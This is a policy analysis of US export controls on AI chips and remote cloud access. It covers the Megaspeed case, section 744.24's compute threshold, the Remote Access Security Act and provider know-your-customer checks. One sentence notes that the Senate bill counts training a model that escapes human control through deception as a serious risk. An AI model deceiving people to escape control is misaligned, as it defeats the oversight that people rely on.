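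Some of the evidence that chips went to China comes from US officials, who noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether a local Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported any, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). The December 2026 indictment also alleges diversion to China, but this is unproven.

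The evidence of remote use comes mainly from the New York Times. According to Cherney at Reuters, the newspaper found that Megaspeed had sent chips to Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to serve customers in China. Of the allegations, this is the closest to an ordinary dedicated cluster. Even if it is true, Megaspeed could rely on BIS's old opinions on cloud computing.

Megaspeed's ownership is disputed. Nvidia said that Megaspeed belonged entirely to a company based outside China and had no shareholders in China, and that checks had found no sign of diversion. Former US officials told the New York Times that Megaspeed's links to China and to sanctioned companies should have ruled out the sales anyway. Both could be right about the facts, because the headquarters test does not cover every kind of Chinese connection.

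US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), they asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June they visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports, and Singapore's police are conducting their own.

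In November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, on the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS will presume that it should deny licences for these companies. The listing makes it hard for Megaspeed to get new chips or American spare parts, but does not require it to give up chips it already owns.

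Megaspeed says it takes export laws seriously and that it cooperated with the inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A complete count with serial numbers would largely settle whether chips are missing, but it would not show who used the chips or who ultimately owns the company.

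### Whether to treat a lease as a sale

A lessee gets the same computing power as a buyer, and usually during the machine's best years. Suppose a chip lasts five years and the value of its work halves every two. The first four years then provide this share of its lifetime value:

(1 − 2^(−4/2)) ÷ (1 − 2^(−5/2)) ≈ 0.91

A four-year lease would therefore give the customer about 91 percent of the chip's value. The customer also keeps whatever it made with the machine, such as a trained model or the results of a weapons simulation. If leases needed no licence, sellers would rewrite their sales contracts as leases to avoid needing one.

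The case for treating leases more lightly than sales is that the owner can inspect the machines and end the lease. The owner also loses valuable property if the customer smuggles the chips away, unlike a seller who has been paid in full.

The value of these rights depends on where the machines are. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions forced Western lessors to end their leases on more than 400 aircraft in Russia. Russia allowed its airlines to re-register the planes and keep flying them, and the lessors recovered few of them in the first year. A lessor with servers in Shenzhen could expect similar difficulties. The operator of a dedicated cluster in Japan is in a much better position because it can cut off the customer in minutes without entering anyone else's building.

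Inspection also has limits. Tom's Hardware reports that in other smuggling cases companies removed accelerators from servers after inspectors had seen them. The June 2025 visit to Megaspeed did not end the investigation. The suspect there is the owner, so an owner's right to inspect its own machines offers no protection. Even an honest owner may hesitate to end a contract with a tenant that provides all of a data centre's income.

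Possession is therefore a better dividing line than ownership. BIS has good reason to treat an equipment lease as a sale when the customer takes the machines away, especially to China. Lighter treatment makes more sense for a dedicated cluster whose operator is independent of the customer and keeps the hardware in a country that cooperates with inspections. A licence for such a cluster could require the operator to report serial numbers regularly, admit inspectors without notice and cut off the customer on BIS's orders.

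## Renting computing power over a network

Most people who use somebody else's computer rent time on it over a network, by the hour or under a longer contract, without leasing or controlling it. The provider keeps the machine and decides which chips serve them. Until November 19, 2026, US export law mostly did not regulate this business. The law controls goods, software and technology, and a customer can rent computing power without receiving any of them.

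### Running a job from another country

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to train a language model on 512 H100s in a data centre near Tokyo. It opens an account and reserves 64 servers with eight chips each. The provider's control software sets those servers aside, joins them in a private network and installs an operating system. An engineer in Shanghai then logs in through an encrypted connection, using a secret key to prove their identity. The engineer's laptop mainly sends commands and displays output, while the training runs on the servers about 1,800 kilometres away.

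The engineer uploads the training text and the program, which is usually packaged in a container with the libraries it needs. The scheduler starts a copy of the program on every chip. The chips process the text, exchange results over the data centre's internal network and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current parameters, so that a failed server does not destroy weeks of work. When training ends, the engineer downloads the finished parameters, and the provider wipes the servers for the next customer.

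| What is involved | Where it goes | Export of a controlled American item? |
|---|---|---|
| Training text and program | Shanghai to Tokyo | No, unless they contain controlled American code or data |
| Commands | Shanghai to Tokyo | No |
| Progress reports and error messages | Tokyo to Shanghai | No |
| Finished parameters | Tokyo to Shanghai | Generally no, because the customer made them |
| Chips, drivers and libraries | Nowhere | No |

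Training a large AI model on a remote supercomputer requires relatively little network traffic. Uploading sixty terabytes of text, enough to train a very large model, takes about 13 hours over a ten-gigabit-per-second line. Downloading a finished model with 400 billion 16-bit parameters over the same line takes 11 minutes.

The chips crossed a border once, when a supplier shipped them to Japan. That shipment was an export or a reexport, but the older rules focused mainly on the recipient, which was the Japanese operator.

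### The advisory opinions of 2009 to 2014

In October 2008 a company asked BIS for an advisory opinion on cloud computing and grid computing, in which a customer's program runs on a loose group of computers in different places. In its reply of January 13, 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) described customers who stored data or ran "pre-determined programs" on their own data. It concluded that providing computing capacity was a service and therefore not subject to the EAR.

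In a summary of the opinions, DeButts (2014) notes that this conclusion holds only if the provider does not export controlled software or technology while providing the service. Sending the customer a controlled program to install on a laptop, for example, is an ordinary export.

The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that the early opinions covered few situations and left users responsible for compliance. If an American engineer uploads controlled aircraft drawings to a rented server in Ireland, the engineer, not the provider, has exported them.

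"Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", a January 2011 opinion in the *Advisory Opinions* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), dealt with the provider's own staff. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. BIS decided that a provider did not need licences for foreign administrators merely because customers kept controlled data on the servers those administrators maintained, since the provider was not the exporter of that data.

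In November 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) applied the 2009 reasoning to online shops whose customers use a program on the provider's servers without downloading it. By then it was fairly clear that a foreign customer could use American software and hardware remotely, provided that no code, licence key or controlled technology reached the customer.

Under this reasoning, one server and ten thousand servers are both "capacity", so the amount of computing power makes no difference. That mattered little in 2009, when few customers rented enough machines for a large scientific job, but the opinions stayed in place as cloud services grew, and Chinese organisations took advantage of them. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had paid 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, for an Amazon cloud account with access to A100 and H100 chips. Shipping those chips to the university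 would have required a licence.

Other rules still applied to American providers. Treasury sanctions forbid services to the people and companies they name, and section 744.6 restricts Americans' support for foreign weapons programmes even when that support involves no export. An American provider therefore could not knowingly rent a cluster to a Chinese missile designer, but it could rent one to a Chinese AI company.

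### The policy statement of May 2025

BIS issued a policy statement on AI training on May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Under the statement, a person may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data-centre operator, to change the use of chips the operator already has or, if the person is American, to provide support or services. This applies if the person knows that the chips will train a model for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also warned that it could put foreign operators that train such models on the Entity List.

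The statement explained how existing end-use controls apply when the dangerous product is a trained model and the computer belongs to someone else. It created no new licence requirement.

Its practical reach was small because it depended on the supplier knowing what the customer would use the computing power for. An operator can usually tell that a customer is Chinese and is training a large model, but rarely what the model will be for, and often the customer has not decided. A model that translates documents and writes code can be as useful to a car company as to an intelligence service. Unless the customer was a known military institute, most suppliers could honestly say they did not know.

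But the statement introduced the legal method that the 2026 rule relies on. It left the 2009 opinion unchanged and made the licence for the chips depend on the data centre's customers.

### Section 744.24

The rule of November 19, 2026 removes the need to know what the customer will do. Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going into a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies covered by the headquarters test, in practice mostly Chinese ones. A "significant volume" is an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000.

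The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, throughout. BIS explains in a footnote that an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, replaced "artificial intelligence" with this term. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip, and the rule applies whether or not anyone builds a machine more intelligent than people.

The requirement applies worldwide and covers both direct and indirect access. If the Tokyo data centre sells capacity to a reseller in Singapore that serves the Shanghai company, the supplier who knows this still needs a licence.

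According to Morrison Foerster, the section covers advanced chips and computers that contain them (entries 3A090 and 4A090 on the Commerce Control List), some related products from other entries, such as servers with encryption functions, and associated software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory sold separately. It also removes the *de minimis* exemption, which normally keeps foreign products with only a little controlled American content outside the EAR. A Japanese server containing American chips is therefore covered even if the chips are a small part of its value.

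**Knowledge.** The EAR define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if someone deliberately ignores or avoids the facts. An exporter who sells 2,000 H100s to an operator whose only announced customer is a Chinese internet company therefore cannot avoid a finding of knowledge by never asking what the chips are for. An exporter who sells to an operator with hundreds of customers, makes proper enquiries and finds no large Chinese one is in a much better position, even if one turns up later, because the test applies at the time of the transaction.

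An operator also needs a licence if it takes on Chinese customers above the threshold after its chips arrive. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the holder of the chips took no part in the original export. For example, a Japanese operator that opens in 2027 with only Japanese customers would need a licence in 2028 before renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, even though the chips would not move.

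This provision comes closest to regulating remote access itself, and its legal basis is less secure than that of the rest of the section. To apply export law to chips that do not move, BIS has to treat a new customer as a change of end use or end user. A public cloud owner that has always rented to changing customers can argue that the use has not changed.

**Existing services.** Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS threatens those that do not with "future export restrictions". It does not specify these, but it mentions the Entity List and temporary bans on receiving exports for foreign companies that take part in evasion. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system. Operators need new chips every few years and spare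 parts every week, so the threat of export restrictions has some force even where American officials cannot enter the building. A separate clause gives certain shipments that were already under way 30 days to arrive.

BIS will review licence applications case by case. This is milder than its supercomputer end-use control, which carries a presumption of denial. A supplier who wants to send 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company's supercomputer in Shenzhen should expect a refusal, but one who wants to send them to Japan for the same company to use remotely may get a licence. In this respect BIS treats access as less dangerous than possession, although it describes the section as an extension of its controls on shipments.

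The section is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up capacity to be central issues. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems and counts together data centres that work as one facility.

### What fits under the threshold

It takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, so a customer may rent up to 94 eight-chip servers. It takes fewer of the newer chips to exceed it. The figures below for Nvidia's Blackwell generation are for the versions it sells in racks of 72.

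| Chip | TPP | Chips to reach 12,000,000 | Space they fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 servers of eight |
| Blackwell | 40,000 | 300 | 4.2 racks |
| Blackwell Ultra | 60,000 | 200 | 2.8 racks |

The last row shows an oddity in the measure. Blackwell Ultra has a higher TPP than Blackwell because its 4-bit arithmetic is faster, which is useful mainly for running finished models. It is no faster at 8 and 16 bits, the formats most developers use for training. A customer who stays below the threshold therefore gets about a third less training power from Blackwell Ultra than from Blackwell.

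How large a model could a customer train at the threshold in 90 days? Dividing TPP by 16 gives the rate for 16-bit training, in trillions of operations per second. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, and large training runs typically achieve about 40 percent of the chips' peak speed:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 × 10¹² × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly double this. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, about 16 times as many. That run would take four years at the threshold.

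DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using far less, about 2.79 million chip-hours, to train DeepSeek-V3, one of the best open models when it came out in December 2024. The company used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. A Chinese customer using 758 H100s, just below the threshold, could repeat the run in about 153 days without a licence under section 744.24.

The threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at one time but not for how long, so someone who rents for a year gets four times the 90-day total. It also does little to restrict the use of finished models. BIS says it wants to prevent the "training or running" of advanced models, but a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 fits on two servers of H100s, so 94 servers could run 47 copies, each serving many users at once.

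The legal threshold for a supercomputer is also poorly suited to weapons simulation. At 67 double-precision teraflops each, 757 H100s provide 51 petaflops. That is half the threshold but about 50 times the speed of Roadrunner, which in 2008 became the first machine to pass one petaflop and which Los Alamos National Laboratory used to simulate nuclear weapons. The older controls on weapons uses still apply below the threshold, but only if someone knows about the weapons use.

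A more immediate difficulty for operators is that BIS doesn't make clear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all customers combined. Its explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in others. Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would have a TPP of 1.6 million apiece and 15.8 million together, and a cautious operator will use the combined figure.

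### Why data centres in the United States fall outside

Section 744.24 requires a licence for an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. An American cloud company that installs chips in Texas does none of these, even if the chips come from a factory in Taiwan, because shipping them to Texas is an import. A Chinese company can therefore rent 10,000 chips in Texas without anyone needing a licence under the section, while 1,000 of the same chips in Japan require one.

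Distance is hardly an obstacle to training a model on rented chips. A signal takes perhaps a fifth of a second to travel from Shanghai to Texas and back, but the delay makes no difference to a training run because the chips exchange their intermediate results inside the data centre and the customer only needs to check on progress.

A foreign customer who trains a model on rented computers can also transfer the finished model to its own country. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put the parameters of some of the most powerful closed models on the control list, which might have required a licence to send them from Texas to Shanghai. In November 2026 BIS deleted that entry along with most of the rest of the rule.

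The gap exists because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS administers, does not mention remote access. The Act gives BIS power over items that leave the country or change hands abroad, and over certain activities of Americans. BIS could control rental abroad by attaching conditions to the chips, but for chips that stay in the United States there is no shipment to which it can attach conditions. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* therefore describes the new section as narrowing, but not abolishing, the old exemption for cloud services.

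There is a reasonable case for treating American data centres differently from foreign ones. US courts can order a provider in Texas to hand over its records, and US agents can visit it without asking another government. The chips are also less likely to be diverted to China. BIS presented the rule as a response to computing arrangements in third countries, which lack these advantages. But the advantages help only if someone monitors how customers use the computers, and a customer doing dangerous work gets the same results wherever the data centre is. Treating American data centres differently also gives Chinese companies a reason to move their contracts to American providers.

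### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress began trying to change the statute before BIS began trying to work around it. The House passed an earlier Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. Representative Mike Lawler introduced the current bill on April 7, 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*).

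The bill would add "remote access" to the activities the government can control under the 2018 Act, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, defines it as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The Secretary of Commerce must first determine that the use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The bill doesn't itself impose a licence requirement, so BIS would still have to write one.

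The bill defines remote access broadly. A "foreign person" can come from Canada as well as China, and can be in the United States. A German student in Boston who logs in to a cluster in Texas would have remote access, although the Secretary would have no obvious reason to restrict it. The definition also includes access that a provider allows through negligence. Criminal cases would still require proof of intent, so a careless provider would mainly risk civil penalties.

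During the House debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner said the bill concerned persons from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and gave examples involving spyware, AI models that help with weapons, and hacking tools. These limits and examples are in the Senate version, not in the text before the House.

Senators Dave McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons introduced that version in December 2025. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office, justifies the bill on the ground that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access. The table compares the two bills with the rule now in force.

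| | Section 744.24 | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government can license | Supply of chips to data centres abroad | Remote access | Remote access |
| Whose use counts | Companies tied to Macau or Country Group D:5 by headquarters | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and persons of four countries, China among them |
| Items | Advanced chips, computers containing them and related items | Any item under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
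| Services | Computing power above 12,000,000 TPP | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure |
| Risk | Fixed threshold | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Data centres in the United States | Not covered | Covered | Covered if the user is abroad |
| End date | None | None | After 10 years |

The US Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) takes its definition of cloud infrastructure from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. The definition covers services that let customers run software they choose, including operating systems, but not finished applications. If a provider runs the training program itself and the customer only uploads data and collects a model, the provider could argue that it sells an application.

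The word "demonstrated" is the other limit on BIS's power. The bill lists several uses that can show a serious risk, including training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build, automates attacks on computer systems or escapes human control through deception. On a strict reading, BIS could act only after somebody had used the item in such a way, though on a looser reading a laboratory test that showed the danger would be enough. The House's wording, "could pose", avoids this problem but leaves BIS with almost complete discretion.

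The Senate bill would also require the Commerce Department to tell Congress how planned rules would affect the competitiveness of American cloud companies, and to report within a year on how to reduce the cost of compliance.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Senate leaders in February to make the Act a priority (*Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate*, 2026). FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed it in June. The House bill is still with the Senate Banking Committee, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup (*Remote Access Security Act*).

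The annual defence bill may overtake the Remote Access Security Act. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the text released on December 8, 2026 would require the Commerce Department to introduce a licence requirement for remote access to AI chips. Both versions of the Act only permit one. BIS might answer that section 744.24 already meets this requirement for data centres abroad, so it matters most whether the final text also gives BIS power over data centres in the United States.

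The Act has become less urgent since November, because BIS has shown that it can regulate much of the foreign market without the Act. But the rule still depends on treating some customers' arrival as a transfer, which a court may not accept. A later administration could also withdraw the rule as easily as this one withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. A clear statutory power would settle the legal doubt, but a later administration could still decline to use it.

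### Use and possession

Representative Bill Huizenga argued for the Act in the House by saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." A chip does the same computation for someone who rents it over a network as for its owner, and the renter keeps the results, as a lessee does.

A ban on sales alone still allows renting, which may be the better option for a single project because it is cheaper. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5.6 million at DeepSeek's own assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Buying 758 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $22.7 million, before paying for a building, electricity and staff.

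The counterargument is that a provider can monitor a tenant and cut off its access, while a seller can do neither. Suppose the US government learns 30 days after the start of a contract that a customer works for the Chinese military. If the customer bought chips that last five years, it can still use them for 98 percent of their working life. If it rents them, the provider can end its access that day. The government would also know from the provider's records who held the account, how many chips they used and for how long.

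This is a real difference, but cutting off customers does not take back what they have already made. A customer that has saved its latest checkpoint elsewhere can lose access on day 60 of a 90-day training run and finish the last third with another provider or on its own hardware. The provider also has to notice the problem and be willing to lose the income.

A weapons laboratory that ran its warhead codes in a commercial data centre in Japan would expose them to foreign staff and, quite possibly, foreign intelligence services. Chinese weapons designers can avoid that risk by using domestic machines such as LineShine. The customers most likely to rent abroad are commercial AI developers whose models the military might use later. Renting to them is less directly linked to harm than selling a supercomputer to a weapons laboratory, which supports BIS's choice of case-by-case review over a presumption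 of denial.

The argument that nobody should be able to rent what they cannot buy is also somewhat weaker now that China can buy more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes mixed signals in January 2026, when the government reopened a path for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China while Congress was moving to restrict remote access. The H200 performs the same number of operations per second as the H100 and has more memory. If a Chinese company can get a licence to own such a chip in Shanghai, treating rental and purchase alike suggests that it should also be able to get a licence to use one in Tokyo, where an operator can switch it off.

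Cloud providers object mainly to the burden and the loss of business. Crowell & Moring, the law firm where Wise works, warned that the House bill could seriously disrupt compliance systems that providers had built over nearly twenty years on the understanding that computing power was not an export. The old opinions let providers leave most questions about controlled data to their customers, whereas remote-access licensing requires them to know their customers' parent companies and how much capacity those customers hold across the provider's sites. In January 2025, Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, made a broader complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule. He saw it as heavy regulation of an ordinary commercial service and thought it would drive foreign customers to Chinese competitors.

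The burden is easier to defend for very large customers, since a provider already negotiates individually with anyone who wants 1,000 chips for three months. The ability to monitor use and shut it off is also most useful with these customers, because a long training run leaves time to notice a problem. It is much less useful against a customer who rents 50 chips for a weekend to run a simulation or attack a computer network, and who may finish before anyone investigates. Section 744.24 does not cover that customer, and lowering its threshold enough to do so would require licences for thousands of harmless jobs.

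## Finding out who uses a machine and for what

A licence requirement for rented computing power works only if somebody knows who the customer is, which company ultimately controls it, how many chips it uses and what it does with them. BIS cannot directly see a foreign provider's accounts, so section 744.24 of the EAR leaves most of the checking to data centres and chip exporters. Some of these facts appear on every invoice, but even the engineers who run the machines find others hard to establish.

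### The customer's identity

When a customer opens an account, a provider can record the customer's name, address, payment details and IP address. It can ask a company for its registration documents and compare the names of the company and its directors with the Entity List and sanctions lists. Software does most of this in seconds. A customer that wants 1,000 chips for three months has to negotiate with a sales team anyway, so spending a few more hours checking its identity adds little to the cost.

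These checks show that a company exists and pays its bills, but not who is using the machine. An engineer in Shanghai can connect through an office network in Singapore, and a reseller's single account may serve dozens of customers. The November 2026 rule covers indirect access, so the provider has to ask resellers about their customers and largely trust the answers.

The US government first tried to require such know-your-customer checks because hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and disappearing before anyone could identify them. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring the checks. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreigners who trained powerful AI models on American servers. BIS combined the two in a January 2024 proposal.

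Under the proposal, American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and of anyone who owned at least 25 percent of that customer, and certify each year that they did so. Their foreign resellers would have had to run similar checks. Because the proposal set no minimum size, it would have covered a student in Brazil who rented one server for an afternoon. Providers would also have had to ask American customers enough questions to establish that they were not foreign.

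Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order still stood, but BIS appears never to have issued a final rule. The proposal would have applied to data centres in Texas, which section 744.24 does not cover. The government would have learned which foreign companies were renting large clusters there, even if nobody needed a licence to serve them.

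### The ultimate parent

Section 744.24 uses the same headquarters test as the rules on direct sales of advanced chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* advises exporters to identify the customer's parent company and its headquarters before shipment, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) recommends tracing the people who ultimately own the customer.

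Finding out who owns a listed company takes a few minutes. For a private company, the provider may have to follow a chain of shareholders through several countries, some of which keep their ownership registers closed, and then rely on a statement from the customer. Where a company is headquartered can also be a matter of judgement, for example if its registered office is in the Cayman Islands, its executives are in Singapore and most of its engineers are in Beijing.

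BIS states that the November rule requires data centres and exporters to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in China and the other listed countries. This duty is wider than the licence requirement. A Japanese cloud company owned personally by an investor in Shanghai may have no Chinese parent company, and so need no licence, but its supplier still has to find out about the investor. The wider duty makes sense because an unexplained Chinese shareholder is a reason to ask who really runs the company.

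Even a thorough check may not establish who is behind a customer, as the dispute over Megaspeed's ownership shows. If Nvidia's checks left doubts about a customer that bought billions of dollars' worth of equipment, a small data centre will not find out more with a questionnaire.

### The amount of computing power

A cloud provider knows how many chips each account uses because it bills for them, and it can multiply that number by the total processing performance (TPP) of each chip to get the account's total. Deciding which accounts to add together is harder. Three subsidiaries of one Chinese group might each rent 300 H100s, with a TPP of 4.7 million per subsidiary. Their combined TPP of 14.2 million exceeds the threshold of 12 million, but the provider will notice only if it has traced all three to the same parent.

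The landlord of a colocation site, where tenants bring their own servers, knows much less. It meters electricity, but it can't work out a tenant's computing capacity from power use alone. A set of 758 H100s draws about one megawatt, including the rest of each server, while 200 Blackwell Ultra chips reach the same TPP on less than half that power. The landlord therefore has to look at the equipment or ask the tenant for a list.

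The rule also adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, an operator might let one Chinese company use 500 H100s in Osaka and another 500 in Tokyo. Each site provides a TPP of 7.9 million, so the operator's supplier doesn't need a licence for either site alone. If the sites are linked, they provide 15.8 million together and the supplier needs one.

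Without this test, an operator could divide one large cluster between two buildings and call them separate data centres. But nearly every cloud company connects its sites, and it is unclear how much connection makes them a unified whole. An operator that copies backups from Osaka to Tokyo every night but never moves a customer's job between them is replicating data, but is hardly running the two sites as a unified whole.

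Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Separation would make it harder to train one large model across both sites, because the chips could not exchange results quickly. However, the customer can connect the sites over the internet, and researchers have developed training methods that need relatively little communication between distant clusters. Separation would do much less to stop the customer from running finished models, since each site can serve its own users. Because the test is based on how the operator has built its network, it can miss risks that depend on how the customer uses it.

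### The kind of work

What a provider can learn about a customer's work depends on the service it sells. With bare-metal rental, the customer gets whole servers and installs its own software. The provider can measure electricity, heat and network traffic but does not normally see the programs. With a managed platform, the customer supplies data and settings and the provider's software runs the training, so the provider can see the model's size and how long it trains.

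In its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, criticises the Senate's remote-access bill for covering only bare-metal rental and recommends adding managed platforms. Compliance would also be easiest on managed platforms, because the provider already has most of the information needed.

The kind of work matters under section 744.24 because BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS reasons that these "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses. That is plausible for the software but not for the hardware, because a customer can switch the same chips from running a recommender to training a general AI model within minutes.

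Mixed use is likely to be common. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H100s, using 1,400 to recommend products and 600 to develop a chatbot. If the recommender does not count towards the threshold, the 600 chatbot chips have a total TPP of 9.5 million, which is below it. Moving another 200 chips to the chatbot raises the total to 12.7 million, which is above it. The retailer's bill stays the same, so the provider cannot detect the change from billing records and has to know how the retailer divides the chips.

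**Telling workloads apart.** Programs leave traces in a machine's power consumption. In 2020 Bogdan Copos and Sean Peisert tested this on a rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and in the best cases their method detected about 95 percent of the target program's runs. In 2022 Benny Tang and colleagues at MIT published readings from more than 3,000 jobs, each labelled with the type of neural network it had trained. Fairly simple classifiers usually identified the right type from about a minute of data on the chips' activity, memory, temperature and power.

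In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that providers could use this kind of data to recognise large training runs without reading the customer's code. Such runs are conspicuous because thousands of chips work at full capacity for weeks and pause together to exchange results or save a checkpoint. Meta reported in its Llama 3 paper that these pauses could change a data centre's power consumption by tens of megawatts in an instant.

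A provider could easily tell a traditional recommender from a large language model, because the recommender's chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The recommender stores a row of numbers for each user and product in enormous tables, and for every recommendation it looks up a few rows and does a little arithmetic on them. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, reported in 2025 that one of its older recommenders used less than 5 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic speed in training, compared with about 40 percent for a large language model.

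The same report described a new recommender, OneRec, which is built much like a language model and reached almost 24 percent. Meta had already described a similar recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters in 2024. As recommenders come to resemble language models, power and activity readings become less useful for telling them apart, and a provider would have to look at other signs. A recommender in use receives new data constantly and is busiest when shoppers are awake, whereas a training run continues at the same rate all night. But recommenders also need training, and a company can run a shop's recommender on half of a cluster while it trains something else on the other half.

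A classifier can still help providers decide which customers to question. Suppose providers check 1,000 customers who say their clusters are for recommenders, 20 of whom are really training general models. A classifier that is right 95 percent of the time would find 19 of the 20, but it would also flag 49 of the 980 honest customers. Providers could manage to ask all 68 for an explanation, but cutting them all off would be wrong in 49 cases.

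That 95 percent is probably optimistic, because the people in these studies had no reason to disguise their jobs. A customer with something to hide could vary the pattern, though this would waste some computing time. Even a perfect classifier could not establish a model's purpose, because training a translation model for a travel company looks the same as training one for an intelligence service.

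### Later changes

A provider may need a licence because of something its customer does. If a Chinese group buys a Japanese game developer that rents 1,000 H100s in Tokyo, the data centre then serves a company with a Chinese parent, even though the account, the chips and the work have not changed. The operator may learn of the takeover from the news. Suppliers may also have to judge whether a company has really left China, as they did when Manus, an AI company founded there, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025.

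Providers can automate part of this work. A program can warn them when a customer's total approaches the threshold, and commercial databases send alerts about changes of ownership. Contracts can require customers to report a new parent company, though this helps least with customers who intend to hide one.

BIS has shown some tolerance for operators who discover a problem late. When it restated the headquarters test in May 2026, it said that bona fide data-centre operators did not have to stop using, storing or servicing the chips they already had until further notice, according to Greenberg Traurig and Crowell & Moring. The November rule is stricter about customers an operator takes on later.

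### Checks as a condition of getting chips

Operators have more reason to collect this information if their supply of chips depends on it. BIS tried to create this incentive in October 2024 with the Data Center Validated End User authorisation. Approved operators could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment, in countries where shipments normally needed one. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, were not eligible.

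According to the Federal Register (2024), the application required operators to list their current and potential customers (unless the law prevented it), explain how they would log and monitor activity, and estimate how much computing power each type of use would need. Operators also had to accept inspections by US officials and report to BIS every six months. BIS could forbid them to provide computing power above a set amount to companies or countries of concern, much as section 744.24 now does for everybody. The operator's own government also had to give assurances.

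A large operator that builds many data centres might accept all this in return for quick deliveries, but for a small one the application alone would be a major project. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, divided the programme into universal and national versions. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce issues interim final rule implementing its framework* explains that the universal version let companies from certain countries build around the world under a single approval.

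BIS has since adopted a blunter method for countries where it distrusts the checks. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk of diversion, whatever the exporter knows about the data centre's customers. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS officials can now question an operator in these countries before the chips arrive, when they have most influence over it. But honest operators with no Chinese customers also have to wait for a licence, and a programme of approved data centres would suit them better.

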